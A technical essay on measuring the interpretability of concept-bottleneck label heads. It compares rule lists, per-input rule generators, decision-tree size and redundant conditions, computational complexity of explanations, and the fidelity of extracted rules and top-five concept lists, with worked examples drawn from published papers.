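The democracy formulas from the entropy-based network can contradict each other. In the printed run, a country is not an electoral democracy if it lacks any one of clean elections, elected officials, civil society participation, equal access to power and an equal distribution of resources. It is an electoral democracy if it has the first three. A country that has those three but lacks equal access to power therefore satisfies both formulas. Counting literals doesn't detect the conflict, and a person who simulates the head from the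 rules alone can't resolve it.

A rule list avoids such conflicts because the reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies. In the invented list "if hooked bill, albatross; otherwise, if grey wings, gull; otherwise, other", the gull rule is written with one literal but applies only to birds with grey wings and no hooked bill. Each rule after the first also requires that no earlier rule applies. This particularly affects what-if questions, because changing a concept near the top of the list can override everything below it.

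Converting a list to DNF means writing out all of these negations. Suppose a list has five rules of two literals each, ten literals in total, and no two rules share a concept. The fifth rule applies only if the first four have failed, and each of those can fail in two ways, because "not (crest and red wing)" means "no crest or no red wing". Multiplying out the possibilities gives 2⁴ = 16 rules of six literals each, or 96 literals for the fifth rule alone. This kind of expansion probably explains how the Bayesian rule list for digits reached 1,352 literals.

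Some of the negations are unnecessary. In the printed digit formula, a rule for "four" includes the negation of a rule for "two", but both rules lead to "even", so dropping the negation would not change any label. The figure of 1,352 is therefore a poor measure of how hard the original list is to follow, especially if its early rules decide most cases.

### Heads that write a rule for each input

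Some rule heads have no fixed set of rules. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a new rule for every input and class. One small network selects the relevant concepts, and another determines whether the rule requires each of them to be present or absent. Both networks read concept embeddings, which are lists of numbers that can hold more information than a single concept score. The head then evaluates the rule on the concept scores alone. For a piece of fruit, the rule might be "banana if yellow and not round", with "soft" left out as irrelevant.

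The rule is readable, but the networks can determine the label by which rule they generate. For a yellow fruit, "banana if yellow" leads to the label "banana", while "banana if not yellow" rules it out. Both rules have one literal, and neither shows why the networks generated it instead of its opposite.

Barbiero and colleagues measure complexity as the average number of literals in a rule. On four of five datasets, the rules of their Deep Concept Reasoner were as short as those of a decision tree trained on the concept scores. On the fifth, where the task is to predict whether a molecule causes genetic mutations, their rules averaged 13.6 literals and the tree's averaged 4.8. In a synthetic task with two concepts and a task with celebrity faces, the Deep Concept Reasoner clearly outperformed the interpretable models that used only concept scores, which Barbiero and colleagues attribute to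 the extra information in the embeddings. Its rules and the tree's had the same average length in both tasks, two literals in the synthetic task and one for faces, so rule length did not reflect this extra information.

They also caution that their figures are per example and that rules for the whole model would probably be more complex. In their experiment on adding two handwritten digits, each prediction needs only two literals, such as "the first digit is nine and the second is eight" for a sum of 17. But when they collected the rules from 10,000 training examples, the table contained 101 different rules, or 202 literals. One of these rules, based on a single example, gives the sum of three and six as eight. The table includes only the rules that the networks generated for those examples, so a new input could produce another.

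*CLMN* (2025) applies a similar design to text, with one network for the direction of a concept's influence and another for its relevance. *CLMN* acknowledges that a classifier based only on these rules would perform badly because it wouldn't make full use of the text's feature vectors. If a model also uses those vectors to predict the label, a count of literals covers only part of how the model makes its prediction.

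### Heads that choose from a fixed rulebook

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* presents the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which learns a fixed rulebook and uses a neural network to select one rule from it for each input, so a reader can inspect every rule in advance. The researchers capped the rulebook at 3 to 20 rules per label, depending on the dataset, and chose the cap partly by looking at the learned rules. In their main experiments, they report accuracy, whether the model recovers known rules and which properties they can prove, but not the number of literals.

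A short rulebook doesn't make the selector readable. The paper proves that three rules are enough for the model to reproduce any yes-or-no classifier: one with no conditions, which always applies, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. To predict "yes", the selector picks the rule without conditions. To predict "no", it picks a rule that the input doesn't satisfy. The paper acknowledges that the selector's choice then simply encodes the label.

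Even two rules would be enough, "albatross if white belly" and "albatross if no white belly". For any bird, one rule holds and the other fails, so the selector can produce either prediction by choosing between them based on the input. This rulebook has two literals and one concept, which is close to the minimum on every count, even though the selector makes the whole decision.

The researchers discourage such empty rules with an extra training term. When an example belongs to the class, the term rewards the selected rule for describing that example's concepts. Each concept contributes a factor of 1 if the rule describes it correctly, 0.5 if the rule treats it as irrelevant and 0 if the rule describes it incorrectly. Rules therefore tend to list everything their examples have in common, like a description of a typical member. The researchers argue from cognitive science that such rules are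 easier to interpret, although they score worse on a count of literals. The term doesn't apply to examples outside the class, so the rule selected for a "no" may have little to do with the input.

The two approaches print rules of very different lengths for the Laysan albatross. The entropy-based network's rule has three literals: a white crown, a solid wing pattern and no white under the tail. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner's printed rule has nine conditions, and the full rule is probably much longer, because the paper omits absent concepts from its digit tables to save space. For example, the printed rule for an even digit lists only "zero" and two irrelevant colours, but the full rule also requires the other nine digits to be absent. A full bird rule marks each of the 112 concepts as required, excluded or irrelevant. If the albatross rule follows the same convention as the digit tables,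 about 80 excluded concepts are missing from the printed version.

The model's accuracy also suggests that the selector adds information beyond the concepts. When the researchers removed the concepts for zero and one from a digit-addition task, a decision-tree head reached 77.6% accuracy and the Concept-based Memory Reasoner reached 94.7%. The paper presents this as a strength, since the model works even when the concept list is incomplete. But the selector in this test read image features directly, so it could use information that the remaining concepts lacked. In the test with the full list of concepts, the selector received only the concept predictions, not the image features, and accuracy was 97.3%.

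A fixed rulebook allows guarantees that a head that generates new rules for each input can't provide. In the celebrity-face task, every rule for wavy hair that can apply includes "not bald", so the researchers could prove that the model never predicts wavy hair when the concept "bald" is present, whichever rule the selector picks. The two-rule albatross book has fewer literals but provides no guarantee about which birds the model will classify as albatrosses.

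## Tree depth, leaves and path length

Each path from the root to a leaf of a tree head is one rule. Each combination of concept values follows exactly one path, so the rules never conflict. Valente, Henriques and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving the compromise between accuracy, interpretability and personalization of rule-based machine learning* that a tree has as many rules as leaves, and that the rules must also be short to be easy to understand.

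### Three measures of size

Maximum depth is the number of tests on the longest path. It stands for the work of simulating the hardest single prediction. The number of leaves stands for the work of reading the whole tree. If every test has two branches, there is always one more leaf than there are tests. Average path length stands for the work of a typical prediction, and weights each path by the share of examples that follow it:

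average path length = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · dₖ.

Here k runs over the leaves, dₖ is the number of tests on the path to leaf k, nₖ is the number of examples that reach it, and N is the total number of examples.

The function "(A and B) or (C and D)" gives a yes-or-no label from four yes-or-no concepts. Suppose the tree tests A first and, if A is present, B. If both are present, the label is yes. Otherwise the tree tests C and, if C is present, D. It needs two copies of the C and D tests, one for inputs without A and one for inputs with A but without B, so it has six tests, seven leaves and a depth of 4. The table lists the paths, with ¬ marking an absent concept. The shares assume that all 16 combinations of concepts are equally common.

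| Path | Label | Tests | Share of inputs | Conditions that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | yes | 2 | 4/16 | A, B |
| A, ¬B, C, D | yes | 4 | 1/16 | C, D |
| A, ¬B, C, ¬D | no | 4 | 1/16 | ¬B, ¬D |
| A, ¬B, ¬C | no | 3 | 2/16 | ¬B, ¬C |
| ¬A, C, D | yes | 3 | 2/16 | C, D |
| ¬A, C, ¬D | no | 3 | 2/16 | ¬A, ¬D |
| ¬A, ¬C | no | 2 | 4/16 | ¬A, ¬C |

The average path length is 2.625, well below the depth of 4, but it depends on the data as well as the tree. If most inputs had A and C but lacked B, the average would approach 4 without any change to the head.

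Depth also says little about the number of leaves, since a tree eight tests deep can have anywhere from 9 to 256.

Different trees can compute the same function but take a reader through different tests, a point that *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) credits to McTavish and colleagues. An input with A and B but without C takes two tests in the tree above and three in the mirror-image tree, which starts with C. The two trees have the same depth, the same number of leaves and, if all inputs are equally common, the same average path length.

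### Conditions that a path doesn't need

An input with A, C and D but without B follows a path with four conditions, although C and D alone determine the label. The pair "C present, D present" is a sufficient reason because it fixes the prediction whatever the other concepts are, and it no longer does so if either value is removed. The path includes A and B only because the tree tests them first.

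Every path in this tree contains a sufficient reason with just two values. Five of the seven paths include at least one unnecessary condition, and half of the inputs follow one of those five. Reordering the tests can't remove all the unnecessary conditions. Whichever concept is at the root, some inputs get the label "yes" from the pair that doesn't include it, and their paths still begin by testing it.

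Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that for some functions even the smallest possible tree has paths with unnecessary conditions, and that the number of unnecessary conditions can be arbitrarily large. For example, with ten pairs of concepts instead of two, a tree that tests the pairs in turn has a path with 20 conditions, although the last two are enough to determine the output. The tree has 2,047 leaves, but ten rules of two literals each express the same function.

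A computer can remove the unnecessary conditions quickly. It takes each condition in turn, lets that concept have any value, and checks whether the input could now reach a leaf with a different label. If not, it drops the condition. On the four-condition path above, the computer can let A vary, and then B as well, and every reachable leaf still gives "yes". Letting C or D vary makes a "no" leaf reachable, so those two conditions stay. In *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), removing conditions in this way took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for one learning program and 0.29 seconds for another.

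Unnecessary conditions are common, even in trees designed to be readable. Izza and colleagues examined a published tree for tic-tac-toe positions, built by a program that searches for optimal sparse trees. The tree has only seven tests, but one of its paths checks five squares when two would be enough. Across many datasets, *On Explaining Decision Trees* found unnecessary conditions on an average of 32.1% of paths in trees built by Interpretable AI and 46.9% in trees built by ITI. Those paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs. Real examples may be distributed differently, so a user may see such paths in a larger or smaller share of predictions.

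Izza and colleagues limited the Interpretable AI trees to a depth of six, partly because deeper trees would usually have had a higher share of redundant paths. This share varied widely between datasets, which the averages do not show. In their tree for the car dataset, 86% of the 22 paths had unnecessary conditions, which made up an average of 45% of the conditions on those paths. The tree for the mushroom dataset was 100% accurate, and 80% of its 20 paths were redundant. In the tree for images of printed letters, only 1% of the 64 paths were redundant.

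Repeated labels may explain part of this variation. If every leaf of a tree over yes-or-no concepts has a different label, every condition on a path is necessary, because changing any answer leads to a leaf with a different label. A bird head with one leaf for each of 200 species would therefore have no redundancy. A head that predicts whether a patient recovers has only two labels for all its leaves, so it can have far more redundancy.

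A sufficient reason helps with verification but can mislead a reader who asks a what-if question. Suppose all four concepts in the example are present. The path is "A, B", so a reader might expect the label to change if B were removed, but it wouldn't, because C and D are still present. To change the label, one concept from each pair must be removed, such as B and C. Izza and colleagues use the general result that every sufficient reason shares at least one concept with every smallest set of changes that alters the label. They also prove that these sets of changes correspond to the conditions on paths with a different label, so a reader has to look for them in other parts of the tree.

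### Counting concepts instead of tests

Path length can also overstate how many features a reader has to know, because a path may test the same feature twice with different thresholds. In a published tree for predicting whether offenders reoffend, which Izza and colleagues also examined, one path has four tests but only three features, because it tests the number of prior offences twice. Two of those features, prior offences and age, are enough for the prediction, so the length of this explanation can be counted as four, three or two.

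*Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* describes Souza and colleagues' measure, explanation size, as the number of distinct attributes on a path. Testing the same concept again doesn't increase this number, so a deep tree can still have short explanations. *Adaptive Multi-Branching* itself limits the number of tests that a prediction requires, and it doesn't claim that the resulting paths are free of unnecessary conditions.

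Step counts also depend on how many branches a test can have. Identifying which of five colours a wing has takes one step with a five-branch test but up to four with yes-or-no tests, even though the reader looks at the same wing in both cases.

### How hard it is to find the shortest reason

Removing conditions one at a time yields a sufficient reason, but not always the shortest one. For the function "E or (C and D)" with all three concepts present, "E" and "C and D" are both sufficient reasons, and neither stays sufficient if it loses a condition. The computer finds one or the other depending on the order in which it tries removing conditions.

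Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason, using "sufficient reason" more loosely to mean any set of values that fixes the prediction. They proved that this problem is NP-complete for decision trees, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the tree's size). For linear models, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

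The linear method ranks the concept values by how strongly each one supports the prediction, then takes values from the top until the rest can't change the result. The invented albatross head from the first section has weights of 2 for a white belly, 1 for a hooked bill and 1 for grey wings, and predicts "albatross" above 2.5. For a bird with all three, the belly alone guarantees a sum of only 2. The belly and the bill guarantee 3, so they form a shortest sufficient reason.

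Barceló and colleagues compared trees, linear models and neural networks on four questions:

| Question | Tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the label? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial | harder than NP-complete |
| Does a given set of values fix the prediction? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
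| How many completions of a partial input get the label "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The last two labels in the table, coNP-complete and #P-complete, also mark problems without a known polynomial-time solution. The comparison for neural networks relies on standard but unproven assumptions about these classes.

Neither trees nor linear models are easier to analyse for every question. Counting completions, for example, means fixing the values of some concepts and counting the combinations of the others that lead to "yes". In a tree, a computer can add up the counts from the leaves towards the root. In a linear model, the weights can combine to cross the threshold in a huge number of ways, but Barceló and colleagues show that the count is manageable if the weights are small whole numbers, and that a computer can approximate it efficiently in general.

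These results concern worst-case difficulty for a computer as models grow, and Barceló and colleagues don't present them as a definitive account of interpretability. For a path with eight conditions, a computer can try all 256 subsets to find the shortest reason within that path. A polynomial-time calculation may still be far too long to do by hand. The proofs cover only yes-or-no inputs with two possible labels, so they don't directly apply to a linear head that compares scores for 200 species.

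### Trees as label heads

Most tree learners work from the top down. At each node they choose the concept and threshold that best separate the labels, then repeat this on each branch. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* notes that choosing each test in isolation can produce a poor tree overall, especially under a tight depth limit.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a tree head in two stages. They first trained a tree on the true yes-or-no concept labels. They then tried to split the training examples at each leaf further, replacing the yes-or-no values of the concepts on that path with the encoder's probabilities. Both stages required the same minimum number of examples per leaf, so any new split had to come from the extra information in the probabilities. They treat this information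 as leakage, which the method confines to the ends of certain paths.

The minimum number of examples per leaf is the only setting that controls the size of their trees. They varied it in a task on handwritten digits, with concepts such as length and thickness:

| Minimum examples per leaf | Nodes in the tree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 147 | 49.6% |
| 20 | 795 | 55.1% |
| 5 | 2,455 | 55.2% |

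The last step tripled the size of the tree for a gain of 0.1 points. The node counts include leaves, so with two branches per test the largest tree has 1,228 leaves and must be at least 11 tests deep. The count isn't enough to determine how much deeper it is or how long a typical path is. Schwartz and colleagues describe their bird tree by its depth of eight, which isn't enough to determine how many leaves it has. Ragkousis and Parbhoo acknowledge that their merged trees can be difficult to inspect for very large datasets and suggest studying individual paths instead.

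Training a tree on probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels removes a limit on its size. The yes-or-no labels in the bird data form at most 200 combinations, so a tree trained on them can't have more than 200 leaves. The encoder's probabilities differ between photographs, and a tree can keep splitting on those differences. Probabilities also improve accuracy. With 45 of the 112 bird concepts, Ragkousis and Parbhoo measured 46.5% accuracy for a tree that used only yes-or-no values, 47.4% for their two-stage tree and 55.6% for a tree that used probabilities throughout.

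Splits on probabilities also change what a reader has to check. The 45 concepts couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, so the two-stage tree uses the encoder's probability that the bird has a solid breast pattern. Below 70%, it predicts a red-bellied woodpecker. Ragkousis and Parbhoo find this intuitive, because red-headed woodpeckers have a plain white breast and red-bellied ones often have orange dots. They also calibrated the probabilities to match how often the encoder is right. But a reader can't check the 70% threshold against a photograph, just as they can't check a standardised score in a linear head. What-if questions are also harder to answer, because "suppose the breast were not solid" doesn't specify a probability.

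Some thresholds cannot be interpreted. In a task on the survival of intensive-care patients, with at least 30 patients per leaf, the tree learned that patients were more likely to live if the encoder assigned a probability above 90% to their kidney function being severely impaired. Ragkousis and Parbhoo attribute such rules to noisy concept labels.

When each leaf had to hold at least 150 patients, the tree split patients with moderate kidney problems by whether the encoder gave that condition a probability above 80%. When the minimum was 70, it split the same group by the state of their heart and circulation, a yes-or-no concept that a doctor can check. Both tests count equally toward the tree's depth and node count.

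## Fidelity of rules and short lists extracted from a head

A rule extracted from a neural head can be short and clear and still give different labels from the head. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an extracted explanation gives the same label as the model it explains:

fidelity(E, f) = (1/N) · Σₙ 1{E(cₙ) = f(cₙ)}.

Here E is the explanation, f the head, cₙ the concept scores for input n, and N the number of inputs. The true labels don't appear in the formula.

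### Agreement with the head and with the true labels

Model accuracy compares the head with the true labels, rule accuracy compares the rules with the true labels, and fidelity compares the rules with the head. Any two of these figures only limit the third. Suppose a head with two classes is 90% accurate and its extracted rules have a fidelity of 92%. In 100 inputs, the head is wrong on 10 and the rules differ from it on 8. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they differ. If all 8 differences fall on the head's errors, the rules are right 98 times. If all 8 fall on its correct predictions, the rules are right only 82 times. In general,

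|rule accuracy − model accuracy| ≤ 1 − fidelity.

The limit also holds for more than two classes. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that, for any three classifiers, the disagreement rate between the first and third is at most the rate between the first and second plus the rate between the second and third. The limit follows from this inequality.

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee fidelity. If the head and the rules are both 90% accurate, fidelity is 100% when they make the same errors, but only 80% when they make errors on entirely different inputs.

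Where the head is wrong, a rule can't be both faithful and correct. The rules with 98% accuracy would make a better classifier than the head, but they reproduce only two of its ten errors, so anyone studying them to find out where the head fails would miss the other eight. The rules with 82% accuracy reproduce all ten errors.

Fidelity as a measure dates from the 1990s, when researchers began extracting rules from trained neural networks. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle reviewed the methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). *Understanding the data*, a tutorial that cites their review, lists four qualities of extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity to the underlying network, comprehensibility and consistency, so comprehensibility was a separate criterion from the start. Trepan, an algorithm from the same decade, queries a trained network and fits a decision tree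 to its outputs instead of the true labels, so fidelity is the natural test of the tree.

### How a constant rule can score 95%

A rule can easily have high fidelity when a head nearly always predicts the same class. Suppose a head predicts that 950 of 1,000 patients will recover and 50 will die. The rule "every patient recovers" has no conditions and a fidelity of 95%, but it doesn't explain any of the 50 predicted deaths. The table compares this rule with two other invented rules.

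| Rule | Matches among 950 "recovers" | Matches among 50 "dies" | Fidelity | Mean of the two class fidelities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "recovers" | 950 | 0 | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Rule A | 930 | 40 | 97.0% | 88.9% |
| Rule B | 910 | 35 | 94.5% | 82.9% |

Rule B reproduces 70% of the predicted deaths, yet its overall fidelity is lower than that of the constant rule. Computing fidelity separately for each class the head predicts avoids this problem. Both figures are needed, because the rule "every patient dies" would match all 50 predicted deaths but none of the predicted survivals.

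Another remedy is to report the constant rule's fidelity as a baseline. The constant rule disagrees with the head 5% of the time and Rule A 3% of the time, so Rule A removes 40% of the disagreement. The baseline is especially important when each class has its own formula. If a head assigns one photograph in 200 to the Laysan albatross, a formula that is never true agrees with the head's yes-or-no answer for that species 99.5% of the time.

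Neither remedy helps if the test inputs vary too little. Lakkaraju and Bastani give an example with two features that are always equal. The model predicts "yes" if the second feature is at least zero, while the explanation tests the first. Fidelity is 100%, although the explanation uses a feature that the model ignores. If the two features varied independently, with each at least zero half the time, the model and the explanation would agree on only half of the inputs.

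Testing on shifted inputs, which differ from the training data, can reveal such substitutions. This is relatively easy for a label head because it receives only concept scores, so a tester can change one score and compare the head's label with the rules' label. With 108 yes-or-no concepts, changing one at a time gives 108 altered versions of each photograph's scores. What-if questions concern these inputs, and users create similar ones when they correct a concept by hand. Some altered versions describe birds that could not exist, so a mismatch on them may not matter in normal use. But a rule that mentions "black back" when the head relies on "black wing" will fail when a user corrects only the wing.

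### Fidelity and consistency of the entropy-based network's rules

*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* reports fidelity for its own rules and for those of the ψ network, the earlier design in which each unit can be read as a formula. It also reports consistency for all four methods it compares. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Fidelity, entropy-based | Fidelity, ψ network | Consistency, entropy-based | Consistency, decision tree | Consistency, Bayesian rule list | Consistency, ψ network |
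|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.11 | 51.63 | 28.75 | 40.49 | 30.48 | 27.62 |
| Democracy | 90.90 | 69.67 | 46.25 | 72.00 | 73.33 | 38.00 |
| Odd or even digit | 99.63 | 65.68 | 100.00 | 41.67 | 100.00 | 96.00 |
| Bird species | 99.86 | 77.34 | 35.52 | 21.47 | 42.86 | 41.43 |

The entropy-based rules have fidelity above 90% on every task except intensive care, and the paper concludes that its network is very close to a white-box model, one whose workings can be inspected. That is fair for digits and birds. In intensive care, fidelity is 79%, so the rules and the network disagree about roughly one patient in five. The results don't include a constant-rule baseline, which would show how often a rule that always gives the same answer matches the network.

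The paper labels these fidelity figures "out-of-distribution", which normally means that the test inputs differ in kind from the training data. But its text describes ordinary five-fold cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into five parts and test on each part after training on the other four. The test examples are new to the network but come from the same source as the training data, so the figures don't show how well the rules would match the network on inputs of a different kind. For birds, the test covers a particularly small part of the head's possible inputs, because the concept labels form at most 200 combinations.

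The paper doesn't give a formula for fidelity, but the bird figures suggest that it isn't simple agreement on each species' yes-or-no answer. The ψ network's bird rules have an average F1 score of 76.10%, so they can't often apply to the wrong species and must correctly answer "no" for nearly all photographs of other species. Simple agreement should therefore be close to 99%, but the reported fidelity is 77.34%. The paper may have used F1 scores for fidelity as well. If so, a rule that never applies would score badly, and the entropy-based network's 99.86% is a stronger result than the same figure for simple agreement would be.

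Different scoring methods also explain why the entropy-based network's reported rule accuracy on birds, 95.24%, falls outside the range given by the inequality above. The network classifies 92.95% of birds correctly and its rules have a fidelity of 99.86%, so the inequality would put rule accuracy between 92.8% and 93.1%. The inequality applies only when all three figures measure the same kind of agreement, and the reported rule accuracy is an average of F1 scores.

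Rounding the concept scores can't be the main reason for the low fidelity in intensive care, because the patient features are already yes-or-no categories. A more likely cause is that the network still depends on concepts the rules leave out. The extraction procedure may also contribute, since it adds rules to a formula only while they improve accuracy, and a rule that reproduces one of the network's mistakes lowers accuracy.

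The printed intensive-care formulas also leave some patients without a label. One formula predicts recovery if a patient has no liver disease, stroke or cancer. The other predicts death if the patient has cancer, or is old and does not have a normal value for a first-day treatment concept. A younger stroke patient without cancer satisfies neither formula. To measure fidelity on such patients, researchers must either add a default label or score each formula separately, and the choice can change the result.

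Consistency measures whether repeated runs produce similar explanations. The paper counts how often the same concepts appear in a class's formula across the five cross-validation runs. On birds, the entropy-based rules match their networks almost perfectly, but their consistency is only 35.52%, so the formulas from two runs could contain many different concepts. Each run trains a new network. Correlated concepts could make these networks differ, or make the extraction method describe similar networks differently, and the consistency figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

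The paper describes the entropy-based network as closely following Bayesian rule lists, the most consistent method. But averaged over the four tasks, the rule lists score 61.7%, the entropy-based network 52.6% and the ψ network 50.8%, so the entropy-based network is closer to the ψ network than to the rule lists. The measure also favours long formulas. The entropy-based network scores 100% on digits, where every rule in its printed formulas mentions all ten digits. A count of concepts also can't distinguish "crest and no striped back" from "striped back and no crest", although the two rules never apply to the same bird.

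### Heads that are already rules

The paper skips fidelity for decision trees and Bayesian rule lists because they are "trivially rule-based". If the head is itself a set of rules, the explanation and the model are the same function, so fidelity is 100% on every input, including shifted ones. This is an advantage over extraction, but it makes fidelity useless for comparing rule heads, since a tree with 1,000 leaves scores the same as a tree with four.

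The guarantee covers the rules the computer runs, which may differ from the printed rules. In the paper's digit tree, one printed path to "even" requires the score for "three" to be below 0.00, and another requires the score for "eight" to be above 1.00. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so no picture can satisfy either printed condition. Before rounding, the thresholds were presumably slightly above 0 and slightly below 1. Shortening a long rule with an ellipsis causes a similar problem, because the reader can't check the missing conditions.

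### Top-five concept lists

CBM papers often explain a prediction by listing the five concepts that contribute most to the predicted class. Such a list is also an extracted explanation, since it leaves out the rest of the head. Srivastava and colleagues print these lists for several models and end each with the total contribution of the omitted concepts. For one bird photograph, the top five concepts in the label-free CBM together contribute 7.10 and the others 4.22. For the same photograph in LaBo, a CBM that scores its concepts with the image-and-text model CLIP, the top five contribute 0.02 each and the others together contribute 41.25, so the list covers about a quarter of one percent of the total.

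A small share doesn't prove that the list is misleading, because the omitted concepts might raise every class score by about the same amount. Srivastava and colleagues therefore tested whether the omitted concepts change decisions. For each species in each model, they kept only the five weights largest in absolute value, then compared the pruned head's predictions on the bird dataset with the original head's. Fidelity in the table is the percentage of decisions that stayed the same.

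| Model | Head before pruning | Decisions changed | Fidelity of the pruned head |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | Trained at NEC = 5 | 0.12% | 99.88% |
| Label-free CBM | No NEC limit | 49.21% | 50.79% |
| LaBo | No NEC limit | 81.40% | 18.60% |
| LM4CV | Dense, no NEC limit | 98.34% | 1.66% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that top-five lists don't faithfully explain all of the decisions of models without an NEC limit, and they recommend training the head to be sparse instead of shortening its explanation afterwards. Their results support that advice but are much weaker evidence that VLG-CBM is better than the other models. Its head has an average of five weights per species, so there is almost nothing to prune, and only the species with more than five weights lose any. A fairer comparison would train the other models at the same NEC before pruning. In the paper's examples, this training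 reduced the omitted contributions for the label-free CBM and LaBo to almost nothing, although wrong or unhelpful concepts remained on the lists.

The test also used different concept lists from the ones users see. Srivastava and colleagues pruned by weight, so they kept the same five concepts for a species in every photograph. The printed lists rank concepts by contribution, so they can change from one photograph to the next. A concept with a large weight contributes little if its score is near zero, so lists based on contributions might reproduce more decisions than the pruned heads did.

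The fidelity of a short list depends on how it is turned into a prediction, because a list for one species doesn't determine how to score the other 199. Suppose the full head gives albatross a score of 10, with 8 from its top five concepts, and gull a score of 9, with 8.5 from its top five. The full head predicts albatross. If both species are scored on their top five concepts alone, gull wins by 8.5 to 8. If only albatross is shortened, gull wins by 9 to 8. If only gull is shortened, albatross wins by 10 to 8.5.

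Srivastava and colleagues also ran VLG-CBM on Waterbirds, a dataset that places the birds on new backgrounds, and the model's accuracy fell from 75.79% to 69.83%. They did not measure fidelity in that test. Comparing a pruned head with the full one on the same pictures would show whether a top-five list remains faithful when the backgrounds change.

### The cost of matching every prediction

Fidelity doesn't measure readability, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful and far too long to read. A table that gives the head's label for every combination of 20 yes-or-no concepts would have 100% fidelity, but it would also have more than a million rows.

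*Logic Explained Networks* (2021) describes a way to shorten formulas by giving up some fidelity. Like the entropy-based procedure, the method builds a class's formula from rules for single examples, but it can keep only the most frequent rules. Suppose a network assigns 1,000 photographs to one class, and five rules cover 700, 200, 60, 30 and 10 of them. The first two rules reproduce 900 of the 1,000 predictions. The other three cover the remaining 100, but adding them makes the formula two and a half times as long if all the rules have the same number of literals. Any kept rule that also applies to photographs the network assigns to other classes would lower overall fidelity.

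The paper argues that rare rules may describe outliers and that including them risks "explanation overfitting". Leaving them out makes sense for someone who wants the general pattern, but someone checking a medical model for unusual errors may need the rules for the ten atypical cases more than the rule for the 700 typical ones.

The trade-off applies to one network and one extraction method, so it doesn't mean longer rules are generally more faithful. On digits, the ψ network's rules are about twice as long as the entropy-based ones but match their network's predictions far less often. The fidelity of the ψ network's rules on the democracy task also varied widely between runs, with a standard error of more than 10 points.

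Rules extracted in two stages can lose fidelity at each stage. *Logic Explained Networks* can train its network to imitate a black-box model and then extract rules from that network. If the network agrees with the black box on 95% of inputs and the rules agree with the network on 95%, the rules may agree with the black box on as few as 90%. Comparing the rules only with the network would miss half of this possible loss.

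Lakkaraju and Bastani build explanations with MUSE, which weighs fidelity against readability. It searches for a set of if-then rules that maximises a weighted sum of fidelity and four other measures: how few conditions the rules contain, how little their features overlap, how rarely several rules apply to the same case, and how many cases at least one rule covers. It also caps the number of rules, their length and the number of groups into which they divide the cases. The weights determine how much fidelity an extra condition must add to be worth including. MUSE can tune them on held-out data, but this doesn't test whether people find the rules readable.

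### Faithful explanations that mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani used MUSE to test whether high-fidelity explanations could persuade people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. The model's task was to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime, using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use. The features the students most often rejected were race and gender, and those they most often wanted were previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court.

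The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender, ignored the two features the students wanted, and was 83.28% accurate. They extracted three explanations with similar fidelity and showed each of 41 students one of these explanations or the model itself, chosen at random. They then asked the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Earlier jail terms and failures to appear | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
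|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust depended on which features the students saw, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Fidelity differed by less than two points across the three explanations, while trust differed by 78 points. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large to come from one or two students' answers. The study measured how willing students were to deploy a model, not whether they could simulate it or answer what-if questions about it.

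A misleading explanation can still have high fidelity when other features reveal the one it hides. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a limit on how much fidelity is lost by hiding it. Suppose that the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model on 1% of inputs, that the best model without the unwanted features disagrees with the original on 2%, and that banning those features from an explanation of this second model adds 1 percentage point of disagreement. The misleading explanation then disagrees with the original model on at most 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 6% of inputs, so its fidelity is at least 94%.

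The same substitution can happen in rules extracted from a label head, because many concepts are correlated. The entropy-based network reduces this risk somewhat, since its rules can mention only concepts that the network weights heavily. But the rules may still omit a concept that affects the label, and an omission was enough to mislead the students who saw the first explanation.

In a follow-up, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore several explanations of the bail model with MUSE, which can show how predictions differ by race and gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. A user can make a similar check on a label head without extracting rules, by changing the score of a suspect concept and seeing whether the label changes.

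## Low counts over concepts that do not mean what their names say

De Santis and colleagues give an example in which the Discover-then-Name model of Rao and colleagues misclassifies a photograph of a great grey shrike as a scissor-tailed flycatcher. The five concepts that contribute most to the score are "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". Together they contribute 2.43, and the other 4,091 concepts add only 0.05, so five concepts account for almost the whole score.

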